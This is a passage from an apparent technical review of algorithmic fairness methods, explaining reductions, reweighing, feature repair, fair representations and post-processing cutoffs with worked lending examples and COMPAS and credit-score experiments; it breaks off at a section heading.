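The output is a lottery over all the classifiers from the game. For each applicant, the bank draws one at random and follows its decision. To see why a lottery helps, suppose the family contains only two useful classifiers. The first has an error rate of 20% and a gap of 10 percentage points in favour of group 1, and the second has an error rate of 26% and a gap of 5 points in favour of group 0. Neither satisfies demographic parity. In the game, the multiplier rises whenever the learner picks the first and falls whenever it picks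 the second, so the learner keeps switching. On average it picks the first a third of the time, so the lottery has a gap of zero and an error rate of 24%.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the lottery's true error rate exceeds that of the best fair lottery over the family by at most 2ν plus a sampling error. Its true constraint violation exceeds the permitted level by at most (1 + 2ν)/B plus a sampling error. For most common model families, the sampling errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, counting each group separately for the constraints. The guarantee covers all the linear criteria and any bounded costs, so the bank can use its own four utilities instead of the error rate. The classifiers need not take group membership as an input. The guarantee does not directly cover predictive parity, which is not linear, and it is empty if the chosen criteria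 contradict each other.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. It assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in the family every round, but ordinary learners, such as the weighted logistic regression in the paper's own experiments, minimise a smooth loss instead, so the stand-in remains in the objective even though it has gone from the constraint. The proven number of rounds is also 2.6 billion for two groups with ν = 0.01 and B = 100, settings that limit the extra violation to about one percentage point. This is a worst case, and *ExponentiatedGradientReduction* in the widely used software package AIF360 stops after 50 rounds by default. The tolerance applies to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be twice the tolerance, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on fairness methods, points out.

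Many institutions will find randomised decisions hard to accept. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* warns that two people with identical data may get different decisions. It adds that the repeated training can require a lot of computation, and that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate.

A bank that wants a single classifier can try a grid of multipliers, train one model for each and keep the one with the best trade-off. With two groups, the search covers one number for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it covers three and six respectively, which Agarwal and his co-authors consider too much computation. A single classifier may also be less accurate than the lottery or miss the constraint slightly.

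Proxy-Lagrangian methods, which Andrew Cotter and colleagues published in 2019, combine this game with smooth stand-ins for the constraints. They suit neural networks, which take a lot of computation to retrain every round. The learner takes small steps to reduce its loss and the stand-in, while the multipliers are updated using the true gap. If the model satisfies the stand-in but a real gap remains, the multiplier keeps rising. The solution is again a lottery, but with m constraints it needs at most m + 1 classifiers.

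### Group-specific costs

If the bank already knows the form of the best rule, it does not need a game to find the costs. Zeng and colleagues use this shortcut in a method called Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification. Under the cost-sensitive loss introduced earlier, the cost of a false positive is also the best cutoff. The bank can therefore set this cost to each group's optimal cutoff, H_a, and the cost of a false negative to 1 − H_a. If the criterion's weight is w(x) = s_a·p(x) + b_a in group a, the formula for accuracy is

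H_a = (1 + λb_a)/(2 − λs_a).

For demographic parity, s_a is zero and the formula gives the cutoffs derived earlier. In the running example, a false positive has weight 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0, and a false negative has weight 0.4 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 0. These are half the weights in the table for the reductions method, so the learner solves the same problem under both methods.

The methods differ in how they find λ. Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification has only one number to adjust, and a larger λ never increases the signed gap if the model is optimal. The bank can therefore start with an interval for λ, train a model for each group at the midpoint, measure the gap, and continue with the upper half if the gap is too large or the lower half if it is too small. (The pseudocode in the 2024 version of the paper swaps the two halves by mistake.) To save time with neural networks,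 Zeng and her co-authors update λ during training. They train without a constraint for a quarter of the planned time, then adjust λ 15 times at regular intervals.

The result is a single classifier instead of a lottery, and the bank specifies the permitted gap directly. But the basic method trains a separate model for each group, so it needs group membership at the time of the decision, which raises legal problems. Its optimality also depends on the cutoff theorem, which requires a model family that can represent the best rule. With a more limited family, the costs still move the gap in the right direction, but the result may not be the best rule in the family. The reductions method is designed for that case.

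### Gaps on new data and unstable training

All these methods control the gap among past applicants, but the bank cares about future ones. Suppose it has 10,000 records, of which 500 belong to group 0, and 200 of those 500 repaid. If the bank approves about half of the 500 and half of the 200, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for group 0's measured selection rate and 3.5 points for its true positive rate. A constraint with a tolerance of one point then mostly restricts noise. The problem is worse for equal opportunity than for demographic parity because equal opportunity uses only the applicants who repaid.

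Flexible models add a bias to the noise. A model that memorises its training data approves every past repayer in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity perfectly on that data. The training procedure then has no gap to correct, even if the model produces one among new applicants. In experiments by Zeng and her co-authors, Fair Cost-Sensitive Classification with a permitted selection-rate gap of 6 points had an average gap of 8.7 points on COMPAS test data. On the larger US census dataset, a limit of 4 points gave an average gap of 3.6. A bank can reduce the problem by keeping some records out of training, measuring the gap on those and setting the multiplier accordingly.

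Training can also fail to converge. The clearest case is adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output, while the first is trained to predict the outcome and make the group hard to predict. The second model corresponds to the observer in Menon and Williamson's account of demographic parity. Zeng and her co-authors say that the method can work well with careful design, but that training can be unstable because each model's task changes as the other learns. The reductions method also tends to oscillate, which it handles by averaging over the training rounds. A bank that kept only the latest classifier would lose the method's guarantee and might end up with a model that strongly favours one group.

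## Pre-processing: changing the training data

A data owner can also promote fairness by changing the records before anyone trains a model. Whoever later trains a model on these records then uses ordinary training, with no fairness constraint. The difficulty is choosing a change that leads this training to the best fair rule for the original population.

A model trained on data altered to be fair can still make unfair decisions. Zeng and colleagues consider data altered so that features and outcomes no longer depend on group membership. A model trained on these data treats the groups alike on the altered data, but later applicants still have their original features. If those features differ between groups, the decisions may differ too.

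### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, developed methods for cases such as an employer whose hiring records reflect past discrimination. In their example, an employer accepted four of five men and two of five women. Their reweighing method weights each record so that sex and outcome are statistically independent in the weighted data. The weight is the number of people with that sex and outcome expected under independence, divided by the actual number. Since 60% of all applicants were accepted, the expected numbers for each sex are three acceptances and two rejections.

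| | Actual number | Number under independence | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, accepted | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Women, accepted | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |

If a learning method cannot use weights, the employer can duplicate and drop records in the same proportions. Kamiran and Calders also describe "massaging", which changes recorded outcomes instead. Here the employer would change one man's acceptance to a rejection and one woman's rejection to an acceptance, using a ranking model to pick borderline cases.

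Reweighing uses only the group and outcome in each record. It does not maximise a utility, since the weights don't depend on the cost of an error or the distribution of scores. It can still reach the optimum by coincidence. In the running example, where scores run from 0 to 0.8 in group 0 and from 0.2 to 1 in group 1, a model that maximises accuracy on the reweighted data has cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6, which are the best cutoffs under demographic parity. The weights move each group's cutoff to its base rate, which here is also its median score, so the bank approves half of each group.

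Reweighting does not close the gap in selection rates when groups have the same base rate but different spreads of scores. In an earlier example, scores ran from 0.2 to 0.8 in one group and from 0 to 1 in the other, and a cutoff of 0.7 selected 17% of the first group and 30% of the second. Both base rates are 50%, so every weight is 1 and the gap remains.

### Fair Up- and Down-Sampling

Zeng and colleagues start from the best fair rule and work backwards to the data that would produce it. Their method, Fair Up- and Down-Sampling, changes how many records each group-by-outcome cell contains but not the distribution of features within a cell. Let H_a be the optimal cutoff for group a, from the formula in the previous section. The new share of each cell is

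- c_a(1 − H_a) times the old share, for people in group a with Y = 1
- c_a·H_a times the old share, for people in group a with Y = 0,

where the constants c_a make the four shares add up to 1.

Resampling doesn't change the distribution of features within each cell, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies everyone's odds of repayment, p/(1 − p), by (1 − H_a)/H_a. An unconstrained model that maximises accuracy approves when the new odds exceed 1, which happens exactly when p > H_a. Maximising accuracy on the resampled data therefore gives the optimal fair classifier for the original data.

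For 100 applicants in the running example, with 50 from each group, the numbers are:

| | Original | For demographic parity | For equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, repaid | 20 | 25 | 23.5 |
| Group 0, defaulted | 30 | 25 | 26.5 |
| Group 1, repaid | 30 | 25 | 27 |
| Group 1, defaulted | 20 | 25 | 23 |

For demographic parity, this matches reweighing, but the two methods differ in the example with unequal spreads. The best cutoffs under demographic parity are then 0.65 for the group with the narrower spread and 0.75 for the other, and the bank selects 25% of each group. Both groups have a base rate of 50% in the original data. To get these cutoffs from a model that approves above 0.7, the data owner has to raise the first group's base rate to 56% and lower the second's to 44%, so in this example equal selection rates require unequal base rates in the training data.

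The data owner finds the multiplier λ by trial, as in cost-sensitive training, but resamples the data instead of changing the costs of errors. Drawing a fresh random sample at every step would make the results erratic, so Zeng et al. keep the previous sample and add or remove only as many records as necessary.

This search removes much of the independence that makes pre-processing attractive. The data owner must know the fairness criterion, the tolerance and the later user's utilities, and must train a model similar to the one the user will train. Like cost-sensitive training, the method also needs data on group membership and a sufficiently flexible model.

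### Repairing features by rank

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, leave the outcomes alone and change the features so that nobody can use the features to tell which group a person belongs to. They link this aim to the 80% rule. Suppose an employer hires 40% of a minority group and breaks the rule by hiring at least 50% of the majority. Menon and Williamson's observer, who guesses people's group from the decisions, then has an average error rate of at most 45% across the two groups. If no observer can do that well using the features, no hiring rule based on them can select 40% of the minority and break the 80% rule.

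The repair takes one numerical feature at a time. It finds each person's percentile within their group and replaces their value with the median of the groups' values at that percentile. In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both scores become 625. A partial repair moves each value only part of the way to its repaired value. Feldman and colleagues compare the repair with a Texas rule that ranked students within their high schools, instead of within racial groups, and admitted the top ten percent of each class to the state university.

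The repair requires each person's group and features, and keeps the new values close to the old ones. It does not maximise the utility of any decision. Feldman and his co-authors wait until after the repair to measure how well a model predicts the outcome.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the method yields the best rule under demographic parity only when applied to the risk scores, not to separate features. Repairing the scores is equivalent to the earlier method of applying one cutoff to within-group percentiles. Repairing features separately can change people's order within a group. Suppose the best predictor of college success, for both sexes, is the test score plus an interview score, and the interview scores need no repair. One man scores 400 on the test and 120 in the interview, and another scores 500 and 0, so the first is the better candidate by 520 to 500. After the repair,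 the second leads by 625 to 595. Restoring the original order would require a weight of 2/3 on the repaired test score for men and 4/3 for women, but a model that does not use sex cannot give them different weights.

Repairing each feature separately can also leave a gap between the groups' approval rates. Suppose income and savings each have the same distribution in both groups, but people with high incomes have high savings in group 1 and low savings in group 0. The repair would change neither feature, yet a lender that requires both to be above the median could approve half of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

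### Optimised transformations

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) treat pre-processing as an optimisation problem in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*. They look for a randomised rule that turns each record's features and outcome into new ones, depending on the person's group. The rule minimises the statistical distance between the old and new data under two constraints. The new outcomes must have nearly the same distribution in every group, and the expected change to each person's record must stay within a limit.

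Without the limit on individual changes, the data owner could replace every record with one drawn at random from the whole population. The overall distribution would stay the same and would be identical across groups, but the new records would be unrelated to the people they are supposed to describe.

Calmon and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 of ProPublica's records from Broward County. They heavily penalised changing an outcome from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", or moving someone by more than one age category. The reoffending rate in the data fell from 59% to 40% for Black men and from 43% to 40% for white men, and stayed at 39% for Black women and 37% for white women. Because the method almost never changed an outcome to "reoffended", it must have changed the outcomes of about a third of the Black men recorded as reoffending to "did not reoffend". A risk model trained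 on these data would underestimate Black men's risk, unless the original records overstated it. With a stricter limit on individual changes, no transformation could bring the groups' rates within about 20% of each other.

The objective here is to keep the new data close to the original, as a substitute for maximising the utility of whoever uses the data. To apply a model trained on the new data, the user also has to transform every future applicant's features, which requires knowing the applicant's group. If the model is not allowed to use the group, the guarantee needs an extra condition that makes the optimisation non-convex, so a search may find only a local optimum.

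### Fair representations

A fair representation replaces the original features. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for encoding the data as well as possible while hiding group membership. The method assigns each person at random to one of several prototypes, which are typical points in the feature space. The probability of being assigned to a prototype falls exponentially with its distance from the person's features (University of Toronto lecture, 2019). If each prototype receives the same share of every group, any rule that uses only the prototypes satisfies demographic parity.

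The method chooses the prototypes by minimising a weighted sum of three losses, which measure how badly the prototypes reproduce the original features, how badly they predict the outcome, and how much the groups differ. A version in the software package Fairlearn uses an approximation of the selection-rate gap for the third loss. Prediction accuracy is part of the objective, but the designer sets its weight, and penalising group differences does not guarantee that they disappear.

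Agarwal and Deshpande, in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, prove that a representation can guarantee demographic parity for every later model without making the best fair rule unavailable. Take the earlier example in which everyone has a score of 0.8 or 0.3, and the higher score belongs to half of group 1 and 30% of group 0. The data owner ranks each group by score, breaks ties at random and cuts both rankings at the same percentiles:

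| Slice | Scores in group 0 | Scores in group 1 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Next 20% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Bottom 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The later user sees only which slice an applicant is in. Every slice contains the same share of both groups, so any decision rule selects both groups at the same rate. The bank approves the first two slices and earns 0.2 per applicant, as much as under the best fair rule for the original data. If scores are continuous, the slices become percentiles, and the method amounts to a rank repair of the scores.

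Agarwal and Deshpande construct similar representations for equal opportunity and false-positive parity. The results assume that the data owner knows every person's group and the full distribution, including the true scores.

### Ideal distributions

In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) consider only models that are optimal under some weighting of false positives and false negatives, rather than trying to control every possible model. They call a distribution ideal if all such models are exactly fair on it and look for the ideal distribution nearest to the original.

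For a single feature that is normally distributed in each cell, they prove that a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity exactly when both groups have the same base rate, the same ratio of the repayers' standard deviation to the defaulters', and the same distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The averages and standard deviations themselves may differ between groups. For example, repayers could average 600 and defaulters 500 in group 1, with standard deviations of 100, while the averages in group 0 are 450 and 400, with standard deviations of 50. If the base rates are equal, a model that knows the group can correct for the difference in scale, and it then satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds as well.

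Reweighing satisfies the condition on base rates, so Sharma and colleagues describe their method as a second stage that changes the features. If it changes only the disadvantaged group's features, finding the nearest ideal distribution is a convex problem. Changing both groups' features can keep the data closer to the original but makes the problem non-convex. They also apply the method to a language model's internal representations of short biographies to reduce gender gaps in predicting occupations.

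Exact fairness holds only on the altered distribution. On the original population, Sharma and his co-authors can guarantee only that the gap in true positive rates is at most √(8K), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. This bound is 28 percentage points when K = 0.01, and it falls to five points only when K is about 0.0003. By contrast, Fair Up- and Down-Sampling produces a rule that is fair on the original population, although its resampled data may be far from ideal.

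### The data owner and the later user

The best argument for pre-processing is that it can let a data owner enforce fairness on models that other people train. Agarwal and Deshpande imagine a government body that releases data to a recruitment agency, altered so that any model trained on the data satisfies the fairness criterion. The agency can keep its usual training software, and the government body does not have to inspect the model.

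Weights and resampled records do not constrain users in this way. A user can ignore the weights, or train a model with a different objective. Suppose a lender receives the reweighted data from the running example, but a default costs it three times what a repaid loan earns. Its model approves 17% of group 0 and 23% of group 1. The gap is much smaller than the 25 points it would have been without reweighing, but this lender does not reach the demographic parity that another lender achieved with the same data. Only a representation that hides group membership can constrain a hostile user, and only if the user cannot obtain the original features elsewhere.

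Such a guarantee leaves users who do not need it worse off. If the bank in the running example has the original scores, it can satisfy the 80% rule at a loss of 0.0038 per applicant. If it receives only percentiles within each group, it has to accept full demographic parity and lose 0.0125. The percentiles also preserve only what predicts repayment, so they may be nearly useless for predicting another outcome. Sharma and colleagues point out that a representation that served many purposes and was fair for all of them would have to make the groups' distributions nearly identical.

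Binding later users does not remove the legal problem of group-specific treatment either, because someone must know each new applicant's group to compute that applicant's percentile within it. So the regulator in Agarwal and Deshpande's example would have to process every applicant's data or give the agency a transformation that takes race or sex as an input.

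## Post-processing: adjusting the decisions of a trained model

Post-processing suits organisations that cannot retrain their model, because it changes only how the model's scores become decisions. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives two examples of this situation: a vendor that retrains its model on its own schedule, and an online service that returns predictions without showing how it made them.

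This approach also follows most directly from the theory. The bank estimates p(x) without any constraint and then chooses the decision rule. Hardt and colleagues prove that this order loses no utility if the scores are exact. Any rule that uses all of an applicant's features can be replaced by one that uses only the applicant's score and group. For each applicant, the bank picks at random a person with the same score and group, and gives the applicant the decision that the original rule would give that person. The new rule approves the same share of people at each score in each group. People with the same score and group are equally likely to repay, whatever their other features, so utility and every group statistic stay the same. The argument applies to every criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups, including predictive parity and sufficiency.

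### The plug-in procedure

Zeng and colleagues call their version the Fair Plug-In Rule because the bank plugs estimated scores into the formula for the optimal cutoffs. With two precautions added, it works as follows:

1. The bank sets some records aside and trains an ordinary model on the rest to estimate each applicant's probability of repayment.
2. It calibrates the estimates separately for each group, using the records it set aside.
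3. It picks a trial value of the multiplier λ, computes each group's cutoff and measures the gap that these cutoffs produce on the records it set aside.
4. It adjusts λ by the same halving search as in cost-sensitive training. Ten trials narrow the interval for λ about a thousandfold, and none of them requires retraining.
5. It compares each new applicant's score with the cutoff for the applicant's group.

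The algorithm that Zeng and her co-authors published leaves out two precautions. The first is calibration, for which Alabdulmohsin suggests standard methods such as Platt scaling. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve that converts a model's output into a probability. The second is to keep separate records for post-processing, as Jiang and Dobriban do.

Suppose the model in the running example underestimates every score in group 1 by 0.1, so the estimates run from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of 0.2 to 1. Without calibration, the search for demographic parity ends with cutoffs of 0.45 for group 0 and 0.55 for group 1. Both groups have a selection rate of 43.75%, so the constraint holds. But the best common rate is 50%, and the bank earns 0.1969 per applicant instead of 0.2000. Calibration would correct the error by showing that group 1 applicants with an estimate of 0.5 repay 60% of the time, but it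 could not correct a model that ranks applicants in the wrong order.

In this example, the search measures the gap correctly despite the wrong scores because it counts approvals. For equal opportunity, the bank should likewise count approvals among people who actually repaid. If it instead computes the gap from the weights w(x), which contain the estimated score, errors in the scores also distort the measured gap.

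### What imperfect scores cost

Hardt and his co-authors also bound the damage that imperfect scores can do. Their bound depends on the conditional Kolmogorov distance between the estimated and the true scores, written Δ here. Among the people in group 0 who would repay, the share whose true score is above a given cutoff can differ from the share whose estimated score is above it. The same is true of the defaulters in group 0, and of the repayers and defaulters in group 1. Δ is the largest of these differences over all cutoffs and all four sets of people, so a model that predicts well for a large group and badly for a small one has a large Δ.

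If the loss from an error is at most 1, the best equalized-odds rule based on the estimated scores has an expected loss at most 2√2·Δ above that of the best equalized-odds rule overall. The same bound holds for equal opportunity. Hardt and his co-authors prove this with the ROC construction, which represents a rule by its false and true positive rates. The best fair rule is a point that both groups can reach. Using the estimated scores shifts each rate by at most Δ, so each group can still reach a point within √2·Δ of the best one. They then find a single point within 2Δ of the best one that both groups can reach, and moving to it changes the expected loss by at most 2√2·Δ.

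If Δ is 0.02, the extra loss is at most 0.057. This limit soon becomes useless as the scores get worse, and it can be far above the actual extra loss. For example, underestimating group 1's scores by 0.1 gives a Δ of 0.23 and a limit of 0.66, which a bank could meet by tossing a coin for every applicant. The actual extra loss is zero, because the error leaves the order of the applicants unchanged. A bank that chooses its cutoffs by their measured error rates, instead of by formula, can reach the same points as with the true scores.

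### When post-processing fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which post-processing does no better than chance although an accurate fair rule exists. There is one feature, X, which is 0 or 1. Half of all applicants would repay. Group membership matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε, and the two are independent once the outcome is known. With ε = 0.1, 1,000 applicants divide as follows:

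| Group | X | Would repay | Would default | True score | Most accurate rule | Fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 97% | Approve | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 69% | Approve | Reject |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 31% | Reject | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 3% | Reject | Reject |

The most accurate rule approves all of group 1 and nobody in group 0, and is wrong 10% of the time. A model trained only to minimise errors learns this rule and ignores X. Someone who later adjusts its decisions sees only the prediction and the group, which are identical. Equalized odds therefore requires that everyone have the same chance of approval, which makes half of the decisions wrong. But the bank could have approved only the applicants with X = 1. This rule has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, so its error rate is 20%. As ε shrinks, the error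 rate of the rule based on X approaches zero, while that of the post-processed model stays at 50%.

This does not contradict Hardt's theorem, which is useful only if the estimated scores are close to the true ones. Here the model outputs only 0 or 1, so Δ is 1, its maximum. Given the four true scores, post-processing would find the fair rule by using a cutoff between 69% and 97% for group 1 and one between 3% and 31% for group 0. The problem comes from the training loss, which counts errors and so is no lower for a model that distinguishes 97% from 69%. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has the same problem.

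A better loss does not help if the family of models is too limited. In a second version of the example, the bank minimises squared error, which would normally recover the true scores, but its model must be linear and use only one feature. The bank picks group membership and scores everyone in group 1 at 90% and everyone in group 0 at 10%. These scores are perfectly calibrated within each group, so a calibration check would not detect a problem, but post-processing again does no better than chance.

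The example is an argument against discarding information before the fairness step. A logistic regression on both X and the group would reproduce the four scores exactly, and post-processing would then be optimal. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, therefore overstate the result when they cite it to show that post-processing cannot achieve optimal accuracy under equalized odds. Still, a real bank cannot be sure that its family of models is rich enough for post-processing to be optimal. Woodworth and his co-authors recommend training under an approximate fairness constraint on half of the records, then post-processing with the other half to reduce the remaining gap. They also prove that the training step is computationally intractable in general, so a bank would need an approximation.

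### Moving scores to a common distribution

To achieve demographic parity, the bank can change the scores instead of the cutoffs. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) describes the method in three steps: learn the distribution of scores in each group, find a common distribution close to all of them, and move each group's scores to it, changing them as little as possible overall. Mathematicians call the last step optimal transport and the common distribution a Wasserstein barycentre.

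The bank finds an applicant's percentile within their group and looks up the score at that percentile in every group. The applicant's new score is the average of these scores, weighted by group size. In the running example, the score at percentile u, from 0 to 1, is 0.8u in group 0 and 0.2 + 0.8u in group 1. The average is 0.1 + 0.8u, so every score in group 0 rises by 0.1 and every score in group 1 falls by 0.1. A single cutoff of 0.5 on the new scores corresponds to cutoffs of 0.4 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1 on the old scores, which are the optimal cutoffs found earlier. The method resembles the rank repair of Feldman and his co-authors, but it is applied to scores and uses a weighted mean instead of the median.

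Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2022), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, proved that this gives the most accurate rule under demographic parity whenever scores are continuous, with no gaps in their range. Suppose the bank approves everyone above percentile u of their group, and let q_a(u) be the score at that percentile in group a. If the bank lowers u slightly, its accuracy changes in proportion to

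n_0(2q_0(u) − 1) + n_1(2q_1(u) − 1).

The bank should stop where this is zero, which is where n_0·q_0(u) + n_1·q_1(u) = 1/2. The left side is the new score of everyone at percentile u.

The same reasoning works for any cost of a default, with the unconstrained cutoff for that cost in place of 1/2. If the cost of a default rises to three times what a repaid loan earns, the bank only has to raise the cutoff on the new scores from 0.5 to 0.75. Both groups still have equal selection rates, now 18.75%, and the rule is still the best available. Under the plug-in procedure, the bank would have to search for λ again.

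*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) proves that, among all scores with the same distribution in every group, the new scores are also the closest to the true ones in average squared distance. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) extends the approach to more than two classes and to fairness constraints that need only hold within a tolerance. The approach does not carry over directly to equal opportunity or equalized odds, because giving all groups the same distribution of scores does not equalise their error rates.

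### Changing few decisions

An organisation that already has a working system may want to change as few of its decisions as possible. Many rules produce the same true and false positive rates, and Jiang and Dobriban's method for meeting several criteria at once selects the one expected to reverse the fewest decisions. Suppose a group has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and the targets are 70% and 25%. The bank can reach them by sending a random quarter of the group to a lottery with a 40% chance of approval.

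The method reversed about 6% of decisions on the COMPAS data and 3% on census income data. These are changes from a starting rule that may already use a different cutoff for each group, so the difference from the original system can be larger. The lottery can also reject the strongest applicants in a group. Jiang and Dobriban suggest restricting it to some people as a next step.

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) keeps the original model and trains a second one, a "fairness adjuster", to add a correction to each prediction. The adjuster uses in-processing techniques such as adversarial training but does not need access to the original model's code. A bank can inspect the correction separately and tune it on different data.

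Keeping changes small is still an unusual goal. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists 16 post-processing methods, of which five minimise changes, five work without knowing a person's group at the time of the decision, and only two do both.

### Setting the trade-off after training

With the plug-in procedure, a bank can change the permitted gap at any time by repeating the search for λ. Most in-processing methods require retraining for each new tolerance, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Sakata and Fukuchi give the example of a company whose language model meets current guidelines, which then become stricter a few months later. An alternative is to train one network that takes the desired trade-off as an input, but Sakata and Fukuchi note that such a network typically has to be about twice as wide to match separately trained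 ones.

In their own method, Sakata and Fukuchi keep the plug-in procedure but change the features it uses. When a bank relaxes demographic parity, it first restores the decisions whose reversal lost the most accuracy. In the running example, these include decisions on group 1 applicants with scores just below 0.6. If more group 1 applicants had scores near 0.6, a small relaxation would recover more accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train a network to transform the features so that scores between the unconstrained and fully fair cutoffs cluster near the fully fair cutoff, while the network still predicts the outcome.

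On four datasets, this method scored better than the ordinary plug-in rule on the paper's measures of the overall trade-off. The gain must come from correcting for imperfect scores, because transforming the features cannot add information and a bank that knew p(x) could not do better than the plug-in rule. The method requires control over training, so it loses one of the main advantages of post-processing. So far it handles only two groups and does not cover equalized odds.

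### Missing group data and small groups

The plug-in rule, the ROC construction and the transport method all need each applicant's group at decision time, which raises the legal problems described earlier. An attribute-blind rule avoids this, but it requires the applicant's other features, so a vendor's score alone is not enough.

Sometimes the bank has only records of group membership in which some entries have been changed at random to protect privacy. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) shows that Hardt's procedure fails to achieve equalized odds if the bank treats such records as accurate. It also fails to achieve demographic parity. Suppose a random quarter of each group in the running example is recorded as belonging to the other group. Cutoffs of 0.45 and 0.55 then give both recorded groups a selection rate of 50%, but the true rates are 41% in group 0 and 59% in group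 1. If the bank knows how often the records are wrong, it can equalise the true rates with cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7. The wider gap between the cutoffs reduces the bank's utility to 0.1625 per applicant, compared with 0.2000 when the records are accurate.

The cutoffs, like constrained training, are unreliable when a group is small. If only 50 of the records set aside belong to group 0, the search can bring the measured gap in selection rates to zero, but the gap among future applicants will often be several percentage points.

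For error rates, Woodworth and his co-authors calculate how many records are enough to distinguish a rule with no gap from one with a gap of at least a given size. The number is inversely proportional to the share of records in the smallest combination of group and outcome. If that share is 2%, their formula gives about 517,000 records as enough to detect a gap of 10 points with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee. Judging by ordinary standard errors, about 20,000 would usually be enough.

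In very small samples, exact equality may require a lottery. If one group contains two repayers and another contains three, the possible true positive rates without one are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second, so the bank can equalise them only by approving all five repayers or none. With several criteria, noise can mean that no rule meets every tolerance on the available records. Jiang and Dobriban's method then loosens the tolerances by as little as possible.

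## What experiments show about the cost of constraints and about the three approaches

A constraint that changes the bank's decisions lowers its utility. The theory does not determine by how much, because the loss depends on how the groups' scores are distributed and on the value of each kind of decision, so researchers have measured it on real records.

### Violent crime in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues made an early and influential estimate in 2017. They used ProPublica's data on Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had scored within 30 days of arrest, excluding ordinary traffic offences. Their sample was the 3,377 of these defendants who either were arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest.

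They trained a logistic regression on every available feature except race, rather than rely on the COMPAS scores, which are coarse and were not designed specifically for Broward County. Given a randomly chosen defendant who was later arrested for a violent crime and another who was not, this model gives the first a higher score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race did not improve the model.

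For each fairness criterion, the researchers looked for the cutoffs that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of all defendants. For conditional statistical parity, the legitimate factor was the number of prior convictions, grouped into four bands. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data, using 70% to fit the model and cutoffs and 30% to measure the results.

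| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| False-positive parity | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low-risk" here means that the single cutoff would have released the person. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk detainee takes the place of someone riskier. For every 100 defendants, demographic parity therefore detains about five low-risk people and releases about five riskier ones. The single cutoff detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants.

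The estimates are less precise than they look. Each test set had about 1,000 defendants, and demographic parity exchanged only about 50 of them. Averaging over 100 splits reduces the effect of any one split, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from drawing every split from the same 3,377 people.

### A lender's profits

Hardt and colleagues measured the cost in money, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They counted a person as a defaulter if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, so a bad loan costs about 4.6 times (82/18) what a good one earns. They found the most profitable rule under each criterion for four groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white.

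| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The single cutoff falls slightly short of the maximum because the same credit score corresponds to somewhat different repayment rates in different groups. Equal opportunity costs less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. Equalized odds costs more than equal opportunity because the scores predict default best for white applicants, and the lender is not allowed to use this extra accuracy. Lending becomes more cautious, and people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan.

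These percentages illustrate the criteria and are not forecasts of any real bank's losses. At the usual cutoff for a prime-rate loan, 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on a given new loan. Hardt and his co-authors used the broader measure because a higher default rate makes the differences between the criteria easier to see.

### Why the cost varies

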